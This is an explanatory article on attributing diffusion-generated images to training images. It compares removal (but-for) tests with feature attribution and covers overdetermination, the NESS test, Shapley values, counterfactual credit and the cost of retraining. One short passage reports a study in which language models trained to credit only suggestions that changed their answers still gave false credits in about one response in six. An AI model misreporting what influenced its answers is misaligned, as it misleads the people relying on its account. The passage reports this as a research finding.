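# What it means to attribute an AI-generated image to its training images: removal tests and visual features

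## Two meanings of "this image came from that one"

Training data attribution assigns responsibility for a model's output to particular items in its training data. An image generator is a neural network that turns written descriptions into pictures. Its developers train it on a very large collection of existing pictures, sometimes billions. When it produces a portrait or a landscape, people ask whose pictures the image came from. In *When AI art has no author*, Gordon (2026) described that question as central to lawsuits, licensing deals and proposed regulations around the world.

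Suppose a generator produces a painting of a swimming pool in hard sunlight, with a white splash and no swimmer, and the result looks like the work of David Hockney, who painted *A Bigger Splash* in 1967. Someone who says the picture came from Hockney could mean that the generator would have produced something different if its developers had left his work out of the training data. They could also mean that Hockney's work supplied the picture's visible features, such as the flat colour, the clean edges and the shape of the splash. Both meanings give the same answer for a forger copying a single canvas, but they may not for a model that learned from millions of images.

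Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, discussed the Hockney case with Zheng Dai. Dai and David Gifford, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had just published a study of how generated images change when training data is missing. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that a model could still generate something resembling the painting if the remaining data contained traces of it. Yavuz suggested that these might be parodies, glimpses of the canvas, or derivative images that echo it. In that case, Hockney's own paintings would have made no difference to the output, even though it contained his splash. Paul Melcher, who has long worked in photo licensing, made a similar distinction in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. He argued that removal takes out one file, while the work survives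 in the reproductions, crops and descriptions that any large collection holds. If an output is recognisably a particular painting, the information came from somewhere in the training data.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) estimated which training images steer a generation toward its final picture and which steer it away. Without an image that steers it away, the picture would have come out differently, yet that image need not have supplied anything visible in it. By their estimates, the images that steer away look more and more like the final picture as generation proceeds, so a training image can strongly resemble a picture that it steered the generation away from.

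### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image from the training set, add random noise to it, and have a neural network predict the noise. The amount of noise depends on a step number $t$, which usually runs from 1 to 1,000:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as $t$ rises. At a low step the image is slightly speckled; at the highest steps almost nothing but static remains. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number and the image's caption $c$, and outputs its guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to shrink the average squared error of the guess:

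$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon\|^2\,\right]$$

This average error is the training loss. Every image in the collection influences the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which image caused which adjustment. Attribution is a research problem because this information can't be looked up.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture remains. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption and guides each prediction. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. If the program adds no fresh randomness along the way, the same model, prompt and seed produce the same picture. Changing the seed produces a different picture for the same prompt.

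Seeds matter to attribution because they let researchers compare what two models make from the same starting noise. If separately trained models turned that noise into unrelated pictures, nobody could tell the effect of removing a training image from chance variation in training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models trained on the same data usually turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even when their architectures and training procedures differ. They generated images from 10,000 noise samples and counted how often a copy-detection network gave the two models' images a similarity score above 0.6. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator, did not show this agreement. Among diffusion models, agreement was strong both when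 the training set was small enough for the model to memorise and when it was large enough for the model to produce new images, but it was weaker in between, so same-seed comparisons are less reliable there.

### The two definitions

But-for attribution is named after the legal test of whether a harm would have happened but for someone's act. A training item is responsible for an output if the output would have been different had the item been absent from training. The model that training without the item would have produced is called the counterfactual model. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) applied this meaning to sets of images, calling a set influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer reproduce the output image.

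Under feature attribution, a training item is responsible if it supplied visual features found in the output, such as shapes, textures, composition or style. (In machine learning, "feature attribution" more often means scoring parts of an input, such as a photograph's pixels, by their effect on a prediction.) A claim that a training image is responsible in this sense is incomplete unless it names the feature. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a generated watercolour dog, where one training image may mainly support the dog and another the watercolour style. Georgiev and colleagues made the same point about backgrounds and foreground objects.

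An experiment in *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) shows how much attribution can depend on which feature of an image is being explained. The researchers trained a generator on about nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings, and then fine-tuned it on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. The adapted model could imitate the artists. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred its style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used model trained on a great deal of art, when that model was prompted with the artist's name. The few Matisse paintings are the obvious source of the style in a Matisse-style output, but an attribution method ranked photographs highest for one such picture, and did the same for a Lichtenstein-style picture. For a Picasso-style picture, the top five were all paintings. The method ranks images by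 similarity and removes nothing, so its results don't answer the but-for question. They do suggest that a single ranking for a whole picture can favour images that influenced the scene over the few the model learned the style from.

Saying that a training image supplied a feature of the output is a stronger claim than saying that the two images share it. Two images can share a composition because one derives from the other, because both derive from a third, or by chance. A shared feature is therefore evidence for feature attribution, but proving it requires showing that the feature passed from the training image into the output.

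### The but-for effect as a formula

The but-for definition translates directly into a quantity. Write $D$ for the training set and $S$ for the items under test. Let $G_D(\epsilon, c)$ be the image that the full model makes from starting noise $\epsilon$ and prompt $c$, and $G_{D \setminus S}(\epsilon, c)$ the image that the counterfactual model makes from the same noise and prompt. The effect of $S$ is the distance between them:

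$$\Delta_S(\epsilon, c) = d\big(G_D(\epsilon, c),\; G_{D \setminus S}(\epsilon, c)\big)$$

A value of zero means that the two images are identical under the chosen distance $d$. The effect is specific to one seed and one prompt, so the same painting could strongly affect one output and have no effect on another.

Researchers also use a variant that compares losses instead of images. They add noise to the original output, as in training, and measure how much worse the counterfactual model predicts that noise than the full model does. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports both measures, as image deviation and loss deviation. The two can disagree, because a counterfactual model might still predict the noise added to the original image well but no longer generate that image from the same seed.

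### Embeddings and the choice of distance

Many attribution methods, and some distance measures, rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images so that similar images lie close together. Two common sources are CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and DINO, which is trained on images without labels. The usual score for comparing two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which equals 1 when $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction. A similarity search computes embeddings for the output and every training image, then ranks the training images by their score against the output. The search takes little compute and needs no retraining, but the score depends only on the images and not on how the generator was trained. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and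 colleagues (2023) warned that the networks behind these embeddings were trained for other tasks, and that visual similarity is not the same as influence.

In the but-for formula, embeddings instead measure how much an output changed after a removal. The simplest alternative is to compare pixels, for instance by averaging the squared differences between corresponding points. But pixel distance is sensitive to changes that a viewer would consider trivial, such as shifting a face slightly to the left, which changes many pixels. Embedding distance changes little after such a shift and responds more to a change of subject or style, but it can miss a small detail that matters to the person who drew it.

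The choice of meaning affects the results. In 2024, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues experimented on a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed sets of training images that various methods had picked as influential, retrained the model, and regenerated the picture from the same noise and prompt. They also removed random images for comparison. The figures below are averages after removing 4,000 images. D-TRAK estimates influence from the model's gradients, the quantities that guide its training.

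| How the 4,000 images were chosen | Pixel difference (higher = more change) | CLIP similarity (lower = more change) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.040 | 0.79 |
| Most similar by DINO embedding | 0.059 | 0.63 |
| D-TRAK | 0.078 | 0.64 |

D-TRAK found far more influential images than the DINO search when change was measured in pixels, but the two were level when it was measured with CLIP. Removing random training images also changed the generated pictures. Removing 500 changed them about as much as removing 4,000, which suggests that most of this change came from retraining itself. "Would have been different" therefore needs a threshold for how much change counts beyond what retraining causes anyway, and whoever applies the formula has to choose it.

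### What gets removed

The other choice in the formula is $S$, the unit of removal. It may be one file, all copies of a work, all works by an artist, or all photographs of a person. Dai and Gifford tested removing single images, all of an artist's images, and all images of a person. They reported that the effect of any single removal shrinks as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay.

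Counts of training images show why the unit of removal matters. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found about 213,000 images of Van Gogh's art in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model. They also estimated that a model must see between 200 and 600 images of a style or a face before it can imitate it recognisably. Deleting one Van Gogh image should therefore have no effect on the model's ability to imitate his style. Deleting 99 out of every 100 would leave about 2,100, still well above the threshold, while deleting all of them would put the count below it. The threshold is approximate, because the estimate comes from comparing artists and people who appear more or less often in the data, without any retraining, and assumes that every image of a style contributes equally. But 213,000 is so far above 600 that even a large error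 in the threshold would not change the result for a single image.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) studied removal by group, with an artistic style or a class of object as the unit. It noted that adding up the effects of removing single images generally does not give the effect of removing the group, because the images interact through what the model learns from them jointly. Removing a thousand images together can change the picture completely even when removing any one of them has almost no effect. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for an effect and removing any one of them changes nothing.

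Deciding which images belong to a unit also takes work. Captions are a poor guide. Verma and colleagues found that a person or style named in a caption appears in only about 60% of the images with such captions, and they had to use a classifier to filter out the rest. A caption search would also miss any copy without an identifying caption. Anyone who reports that an artist's work had no effect on an output should say which files counted as the artist's work and how they found them.

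### Two other questions called attribution

Model attribution means identifying which generator made a given image. A newspaper does this when it tries to establish whether a suspicious photograph came from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. The answer doesn't show which training images contributed to the picture. Wang, Efros and colleagues started from a known generator.

Other research traces a picture to the words of its prompt. DAAM uses the network's cross-attention, which links words to regions of the image, to show where each word had its effect. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) is a benchmark for working out from a finished picture which artists its prompt named, sometimes two or three at once. Results like these don't show which training images influenced the picture. If deleting "Van Gogh" from a prompt turns a swirling night sky into an ordinary one,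 the name shaped the picture. But the model may have learned what the name means from Van Gogh's paintings, from other people's imitations of them, or from both, and deleting the name doesn't show which.

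## What the but-for test misses when sources are redundant

The main strength of the but-for test is that it separates cause from coincidence. If two photographers who have never met both photograph red barns at dusk, a generator trained on the work of only one could still produce a barn that looks like the other's. A search for similar images would identify both photographers, while the but-for test would identify only the one whose work was in the training data, because removing a photograph can't change the output if the generator was never trained on it.

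The US Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in its 1991 *Feist* decision. It imagined two poets, "each ignorant of the other," who write identical poems, and said that both poems would be original. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) treats the passage as an extreme case of the general principle that a creator who does not credit an earlier work should have been able to produce the new one without knowing the earlier one.

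Removing a source can show that an output depended on it, whereas similarity shows only that the two agree. Language models have trouble telling dependence from agreement in their own answers. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers trained models to credit a suggestion only if it had changed their answer, but the models still made mistakes in about one response in six. Of 50 false credits, 48 went to information the model did not need, because it would have given the same answer anyway. Those suggestions were in the prompt, so anyone could check a credit by deleting the suggestion and asking again. The equivalent check for a training image requires training another model without that image.

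### Three photographs of a red barn

Suppose a training collection contains three photographs of red barns, and any one of them is enough to teach a generator to draw a red barn from a certain prompt and seed. Let $v(T)$ be 1 if a model that trains on collection $T$ draws the barn, and 0 if it doesn't. With $D$ as the full collection, the but-for effect of removing a set $S$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus S).$$

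Removing any one of the three photographs leaves the other two, so the barn still appears and the effect is 0. Removing all three makes the barn disappear, so the effect is 1. The individual effects add up to 0, even though the barn depends entirely on these photographs.

Suppose the training set also contains a fourth photograph of a red barn, captioned "holiday 2009", from which the model learned nothing about barns. Removing it also has an effect of 0, the same score as each of the three photographs that could have taught the model to draw a barn. An effect of 0 in the single-removal test can therefore mean either that an image contributed nothing or that other images made up for its absence.

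This is overdetermination, the standard objection to defining causes by the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, traced the definition to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." The philosopher David Lewis gave it its best-known modern form. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. This definition still doesn't make the first photograph a cause of the barn. The photograph changed the model's parameters, but the barn doesn't depend on those particular changes, because the other two photographs would have been enough. Lewis returned to the problem for decades, and in *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails.

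Halpern and Pearl's solution was to test for dependence under altered circumstances. In their definition, an event is a cause if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the effect both happened.
- There is some way of setting the other factors under which the effect depends on the event. Setting them that way must not itself prevent the effect while the event is in place.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

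In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match would burn down the whole forest. If the second match is set to "not dropped", the forest burns with the first match and survives without it, so the first match is a cause. By symmetry, so is the second. Similarly, if the second and third photographs are set to "absent", the barn appears with the first photograph and disappears without it, so the first photograph is a cause. The holiday photograph is not a cause, because no such setting makes the barn depend on it. These results use the earlier version of the definition, which Halpern revised in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

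A defender of the plain but-for test could reply that the real cause of the fire is that at least one match was dropped, since without that there would have been no fire. Halpern and Pearl considered this reply and chose not to allow "either-or" causes, though they admitted having no strong intuition about the matter. For the barn, the equivalent cause is that at least one of the three photographs was in the collection. Removing all three photographs tests this, and shows that the barn came from the group but not which photographs could have produced it.

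### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Tort lawyers reached a similar answer for harms that several people cause at once. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright was building on the philosopher J. L. Mackie and on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on the subject and thought no critic had undermined its central claim.

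Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, described the two tests as strong and weak forms of necessity. Under the but-for test, a condition must be necessary given everything else that was present. Under NESS, it only has to be necessary to some set of the conditions present that was enough to produce the result. For training images, that means image $i$ is a cause of the barn if the collection contains some subset $W$, without $i$, for which

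$$v(W) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(W \cup \{i\}) = 1.$$

For the first photograph, $W$ is the whole collection minus the three barn photographs. A model trained on $W$ produces no barn, but it does produce one if the first photograph is added to the training set. The second and third photographs pass in the same way, so all three are causes under NESS. The holiday photograph fails for every choice of $W$.

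Researchers could test this claim by training one model without any of the three photographs and another with only the first put back. But they would have to know about the other two beforehand, and finding every substitute in a collection of billions of images is hard.

NESS also counts many images as causes. If imitating a style takes a few hundred images, as Verma and colleagues estimated, then every Van Gogh image in their count is a cause of an imitation, because any of them could bring some smaller set up to the threshold. NESS only classifies each image as a cause or not, without measuring how much it mattered.

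It also doesn't settle who owes what. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treated causation, legal responsibility and liability as separate questions. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* treats the argument that a victim would have been no worse off anyway as a limit on liability, not a denial that the defendant contributed to the harm. A developer makes the same kind of argument by pointing out that a picture would have looked the same without a certain painting. That may be a good reason not to pay the painter, but it doesn't settle whether the painting contributed.

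The formula with $v$ ignores how the result came about, which matters in the legal and philosophical accounts. Halpern and Pearl borrow a case from Wright in which two fires approach a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. Only the first fire is the cause, although the second would have done the same damage. A model might likewise learn to draw barns almost entirely from one photograph, so that the other two barely change its parameters. Because $v$ records only which images were in the collection, it can't distinguish this history from one in which all three contributed equally. Training usually goes through the collection many times in shuffled order, so such a clear-cut case is unlikely, but the contributions may well be unequal.

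### When the model needs both photographs

Single removals can also overstate what images contributed. Suppose the collection has only two barn photographs, and the model needs both to learn what a barn looks like. Removing either one makes the barn disappear, so each has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, but removing both photographs together has an effect of only 1.

Halpern and Pearl's definition and NESS count both photographs as causes here, just as they counted all three before. Neither test shows whether the images were substitutes or depended on each other. Single-removal effects show the difference, but they are a poor basis for dividing credit, because dividing it that way would give no credit for the first barn and twice the available credit for the second.

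The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids both problems. Imagine adding the items one at a time, in some order, and recording how much the result changes when each one arrives. An item's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ items, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{W \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|W|}^{-1}\big[v(W \cup \{i\}) - v(W)\big],$$

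where the rest of the training collection is present throughout and $v$ therefore depends only on which items from $N$ have been added.

Three interchangeable barn photographs can be added to the training set in six orders. The barn appears once the first photograph is added, and adding the others changes nothing. Each photograph comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If there are two photographs and both are required, the barn appears only when the second is added. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. In both cases the values add up to 1, the full effect of having the photographs.

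The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that always satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total effect. Items that make the same difference in every combination get the same share. An item that never makes a difference, such as the holiday photograph, gets nothing. If the result is a sum of several quantities, each item's share of the result is the sum of its shares of those quantities.

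These conditions seem fair, but they leave some choices open, such as what counts as an item. If one of the three photographers uploads a second copy of their barn photo, each of the four interchangeable files gets 1/4, and that photographer's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Counting photographers instead of files would bring it back to 1/3.

The credit also depends on which items count as participants. The calculation treated everything else in the collection as background, yet a model trained without images of grass, sky or wood could hardly draw a convincing barn. Suppose those other images count together as a fourth participant, and the barn requires both them and at least one barn photograph. Adding them makes the barn possible in every order where they don't come first, so they get 3/4 of the credit. Each barn photograph's share falls from 1/3 to 1/12, although the model and the picture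 haven't changed. Halpern and Pearl similarly argued that what counts as a cause depends on which factors the modeller includes.

A photograph's Shapley value doesn't show whether deleting the photograph would change the output. Three photographs get 1/3 each if any one is enough to produce the output, and also if the model needs all three, but deleting one would change the output only in the second case.

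### Shapley values for groups of training images

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a trained model for every subset of the items. Twenty contributors have more than a million subsets, and training one large diffusion model can take hundreds of days of processor time. To reduce the computation, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, removed many of a trained model's parameters, briefly trained copies of the smaller model on sampled subsets of contributors, and fitted Shapley values to the results. Each subset took between 10 and 23 minutes, which was 5 to 19 times faster than full retraining.

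Lin and colleagues credited groups of images, which they treated as contributors, instead of single files. In one experiment the groups were 20 classes of object, which stood in for the people who had labelled them. The other experiments used photographs of 50 celebrities and paintings by 258 Post-Impressionist artists. To check the estimates, they chose a random half of the contributors 100 times, trained a model from scratch on each half, and measured a property of the images it generated. They then calculated how well the contributors' scores predicted the ranking of those models, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

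| Contributors | Property of the generated pictures | Shapley estimate | Single removal | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 object classes | Clarity and variety of the classes | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 50 celebrities | Demographic diversity | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| 258 artists | Aesthetic score | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Removing one contributor at a time gave useful scores with 20 contributors, but scores indistinguishable from noise with 50 or 258. This is consistent with redundancy, since a larger group is more likely to contain substitutes for any one member. But the three experiments also used different models and properties, so the number of contributors may not be the only reason for the decline.

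The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values because it tests predictions of what happens when half the contributors are missing. Shapley values average a contributor's effect over collections of every size, while a single removal measures that effect only when everyone else is present. For the celebrities, the Shapley estimate was not far ahead of a simple search for similar pixels, which scored 0.22.

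These scores describe a model's output as a whole. The artists' scores, for example, estimate each artist's contribution to the aesthetic rating near the top of a batch of 50 pictures, all generated from the prompt "a Post-Impressionist painting". They do not show which artist was behind any one picture. When Lin and colleagues removed the 40% of artists with the highest Shapley estimates and retrained the model, the aesthetic score fell by only 1.9%. The ranking was informative, but the remaining artists could replace most of the top-ranked artists' contribution to that score.

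### A duty to credit

Livni and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Instead of taking a finished model and asking which works it depended on, they asked what a system would have to do to give credit properly. Their answer, counterfactual credit attribution, is a condition on systems that produce two things together: an output and a list of the works they credit. If the system does not credit a work, it must behave almost as if that work had never been in its data. For a system $M$ and a collection $D$, every work $i$ must either always be on the list or satisfy

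$$M(D \mid i \text{ not credited}) \;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\; M(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

The left side is the probability distribution of results when the system leaves $i$ off the list. The right side is the distribution when $i$ is missing from the data. The symbol $\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ means that the probability of any outcome on one side is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability on the other, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely on one side than on the other. If both are zero, the two sides must be identical.

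This way of comparing probabilities comes from differential privacy, a standard for analysing personal records. An analysis is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Someone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether a particular person was in the data. Counterfactual credit attribution relaxes that standard by letting credited works influence the output freely, so it is the same as differential privacy when no work is ever credited. The length of the list of credited works matters, because any system can satisfy the condition by always crediting every work, which makes the credit uninformative.

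Livni and colleagues illustrated a short list of credited examples with the support vector machine, an older method that separates two kinds of data points by drawing a line with the widest possible margin on either side. Only the points at the edge of the margin need credit, because removing any of the others leaves the line where it was. They also proved that any classification task of a standard learnable type can be learned while crediting a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers, not image generators.

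In its strict version, with both numbers at zero, the condition requires a generator with no randomness to credit at least one of the three barn photographs, even though removing any single one would not change the picture. This result differs from those of both the but-for test and NESS. If the generator credited none of the three, removing the third photograph would have to leave the picture and the empty credit list unchanged. The same argument would then apply to removing the second photograph and then the first, so the generator would draw a red barn after seeing no barn photographs, which contradicts the example.

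The condition prevents a system from using a group of works while crediting none of them, but if the works are redundant, crediting one is enough. A generator that always credits the earliest of three similar barn photographs meets the condition, because removing either of the others changes neither the picture nor the list of credits. The other two photographers get no credit, even though their images were just as useful. If the model needs both of two photographs to produce the picture, it has to credit both.

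### Two barriers for text generators

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, examined whether systems that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time could meet this condition. They considered credit for documents that a system consults while it is running, such as those in a searchable database, and not for its training data. They proved that two natural approaches fail.

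One approach is to make the system give proper credit for each token and then combine the lists. Cohen and Zhang's counterexample has a single document and a two-letter text:

- The first letter is "a" with a small probability $p$ and "b" otherwise. The document has no influence on this choice, so it gets no credit.
- After "a", a system with the document writes "a" half the time and credits the document. The other half of the time it writes "b" without credit. A system without the document always writes "b".
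- After "b", both systems write "a", and the one with the document always credits it.

Every step satisfies even the strict condition, but "ab" is the only complete text that the system ever produces without credit. So "ab" has a probability of 100% among uncredited texts, while a system without the document writes it with probability $p$, which could be 1% or less. This gap can be made arbitrarily wide, so no useful values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cover it. It arises because credit at the second step depends on what happened at the first, so excluding the credited texts distorts the distribution of the rest. Differential privacy does not have this problem, and its guarantees for single tokens do add up to a weaker guarantee for the whole text.

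The other approach is to add credit to an existing system without changing what it writes. Cohen and Zhang proved that this can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text. They constructed systems that write random bits, except that the document slightly changes the odds of the last bit if all the earlier bits match a secret string. An outsider who can only query the system has to search for that string more or less by trial and error, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A version that gave credit correctly and sparingly would credit the document only when the text so far matched the beginning of the string. It would therefore reveal the string bit by bit, so building it must be about as hard as finding the string.

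This second result covers the worst case and assumes that $\delta$ is zero, that adding credits doesn't change what the system writes, and that nobody can look inside the system. Cohen and Zhang left open whether relaxing these assumptions would help. They also found a reason to doubt the definition itself. In their construction, a system starting from an empty prompt almost never writes the secret string, so the document almost never matters. Yet the condition requires the system to credit the document with a fixed probability, however long the string is. This happens because, with $\delta$ at zero, the condition applies even to texts that almost never occur, and keeping their probabilities in proportion forces the system to give credit elsewhere.

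Neither theorem covers image generators that learned from the works in question. Cohen and Zhang discussed crediting individual outputs to training data, but left it for future work and expected it to be harder. A diffusion model also builds its output in steps, so a scheme that credits images at each step and merges the lists would need its own proof that the combined list is right.

### From "no single image matters" to "nothing is responsible"

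Training images can be responsible for a generated picture even if removing any one of them leaves it unchanged. In the barn example, removing one of the three photographs has no effect on the picture, but removing all three removes the barn.

Attribution decay, the shrinking effect of removing a single image as the training set grows, is therefore compatible with two explanations. The model may be combining so many images that the picture depends little on any small group of them. Or the picture may depend heavily on a small group of images that can replace one another, as in the barn example. The second explanation also becomes more plausible as collections grow, because larger collections contain more near-copies and more pictures of the same subject.

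A defender of the but-for test can reply that a claim about single images was only meant to apply to single images. If an artist asks whether removing one painting from the training set would have changed a generated picture, and the correct answer is no, the artist learns something useful: withdrawing the painting would not have prevented the picture. That answer is true because other training images could substitute for the painting, so the existence of substitutes does not refute it.

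This defence supports only the claim that a photograph made no difference on its own. It doesn't show that the photograph contributed nothing, because each of the three barn photographs made no difference on its own and is still a cause under NESS. It also doesn't support a conclusion about all three photographs together. Each photographer could correctly be told that their picture made no difference, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the barn came from none of the three.

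Removing larger groups, such as all of an artist's images, answers part of the objection, but groups can also be redundant with each other. If two painters work in the same style, removing all of either painter's work may leave the style intact. Enlarging the group further eventually makes the test trivial, because removing the whole collection would change every picture. When removing a group changes the picture, the result is informative only if removing a smaller part of that group would not. For the barn, this means removing the photographs in pairs as well as all together. The barn remains whichever pair is removed, so the smallest group whose removal changes the picture is all three.

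## Retraining a model without the image

The most direct way to find out whether a training image affected what a model generates is to train another model without it. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues call this the "gold standard" for testing attribution. Methods that need less computation only estimate how the second model would behave, whereas retraining lets researchers look at the pictures it makes.

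The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the items under test from the training set.
2. Train a new model from scratch on the rest, with the same architecture and settings.
3. Generate a picture from the same seed and prompt as the original.
4. Measure how much the two pictures differ.

Training has to start from scratch because the removed image influenced the existing model's parameters, and further training on the other images might not erase that influence.

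A careful test also checks that the removal changed the picture in question more than the model's other pictures. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues did this for 40 generated pictures, removing the 500 training images that their method ranked highest for each one. The retrained models' versions of those pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals. The average was 0.86 for pictures from similar prompts and 0.79 for unrelated pictures, about the same as after removing random images. In one case, the retrained model could no longer produce a particular bus but still drew other buses much as before.

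### What retraining costs

Testing every image in a collection of $N$ separately takes $N$ training runs. Testing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$, and testing every subset takes $2^N$. If a collection has 160,000 images and each run takes 10 GPU-hours, meaning 10 hours on one of the processors that train neural networks, testing every image separately would take 1.6 million GPU-hours.

| What to test | Training runs | GPU-hours |
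|---|---|---|
| One image | 1 | 10 |
| Every image separately | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| Every pair | 12.8 billion | 128 billion |
| Every subset | $2^{160{,}000}$ | A number with more than 48,000 digits |

A company with 1,000 GPUs could retrain the model without each image in turn in about 67 days. It would have to do this only once, because the same 160,000 models could regenerate any picture. Redundancy among the training images makes it important to test removing pairs and larger groups too, but the pairs alone would take those GPUs more than 14,000 years.

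Ten hours is a modest assumption, since Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues needed about 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each of their models. They didn't retrain with single images removed, but their experiments on that collection still took about 77,000 GPU-hours, enough to train roughly 4,800 such models.

Commercial models would require more retraining runs, and each run would take more compute. With a billion images and 100,000 GPU-hours per run, removing each image in turn would take 100 trillion GPU-hours. Even testing one painting would mean paying to train the whole model again, and an artist outside the company has neither the training data nor the code. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) still describes retraining once for every training image as computationally infeasible.

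### Training randomness

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because each run starts from random parameters, goes through the images in a random order and adds random noise to them. When a generated picture changes after retraining without a training image, some of the change comes from the removal and some from chance.

When a model is retrained without a single image, chance may account for most of the change in its output. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random starting parameters and the random grouping of examples often obscure the influence of one training example on a model's predictions. Examples with a consistent influence across runs were rare, and the researchers recommended trusting attribution only for those.

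Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose a removal has a true effect of $\delta$, and the measured effect varies from one pair of runs to the next with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average over $r$ pairs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$, so for the effect to stand out by two standard errors,

$$r \geq \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation, this takes 400 pairs of runs. For the collection of 160,000 images, removing each image individually would then take about 640 million GPU-hours instead of 1.6 million.

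Researchers do run such tests on a very small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) includes one on a small language model with 1,024 training passages, 50 of which the researchers removed one at a time. They repeated the experiment with 50 training seeds. Unlike the seed that sets a picture's starting noise, a training seed fixed the models' starting parameters and the order of their data, so less of the difference between models with the same seed came from chance. Each seed required one model trained on all the passages and 50 with one missing, or 2,550 runs in total.

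Researchers also disagree about what a removal test should measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a trained model as one random draw from the many that the same data could have produced, and measures how a removal changes the whole range of outcomes. *MAGIC* (2025) instead predicts how one particular model would have changed. The results can differ, because a painting might have altered a picture from one company's model by chance during training, yet make no difference on average across many retrained models. The particular model seems more relevant to a dispute over an existing picture, and the average to a general claim about how image generators use their data.

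### Seed consistency

Step 3 relies on the fact that separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same starting noise into similar pictures. Georgiev and colleagues named this property seed consistency and found it in Stable Diffusion too, where different versions of the model produced more similar pictures from the same seed than from different seeds.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, explained that diffusion models have this property because the training data determine the direction in which a noisy image should move at each step. Well-trained models therefore tend to follow similar paths. Older generators such as generative adversarial networks turn a list of random numbers into a picture, but nothing in their training ties a particular list to a particular picture, so two such models can produce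 the same range of pictures from different lists.

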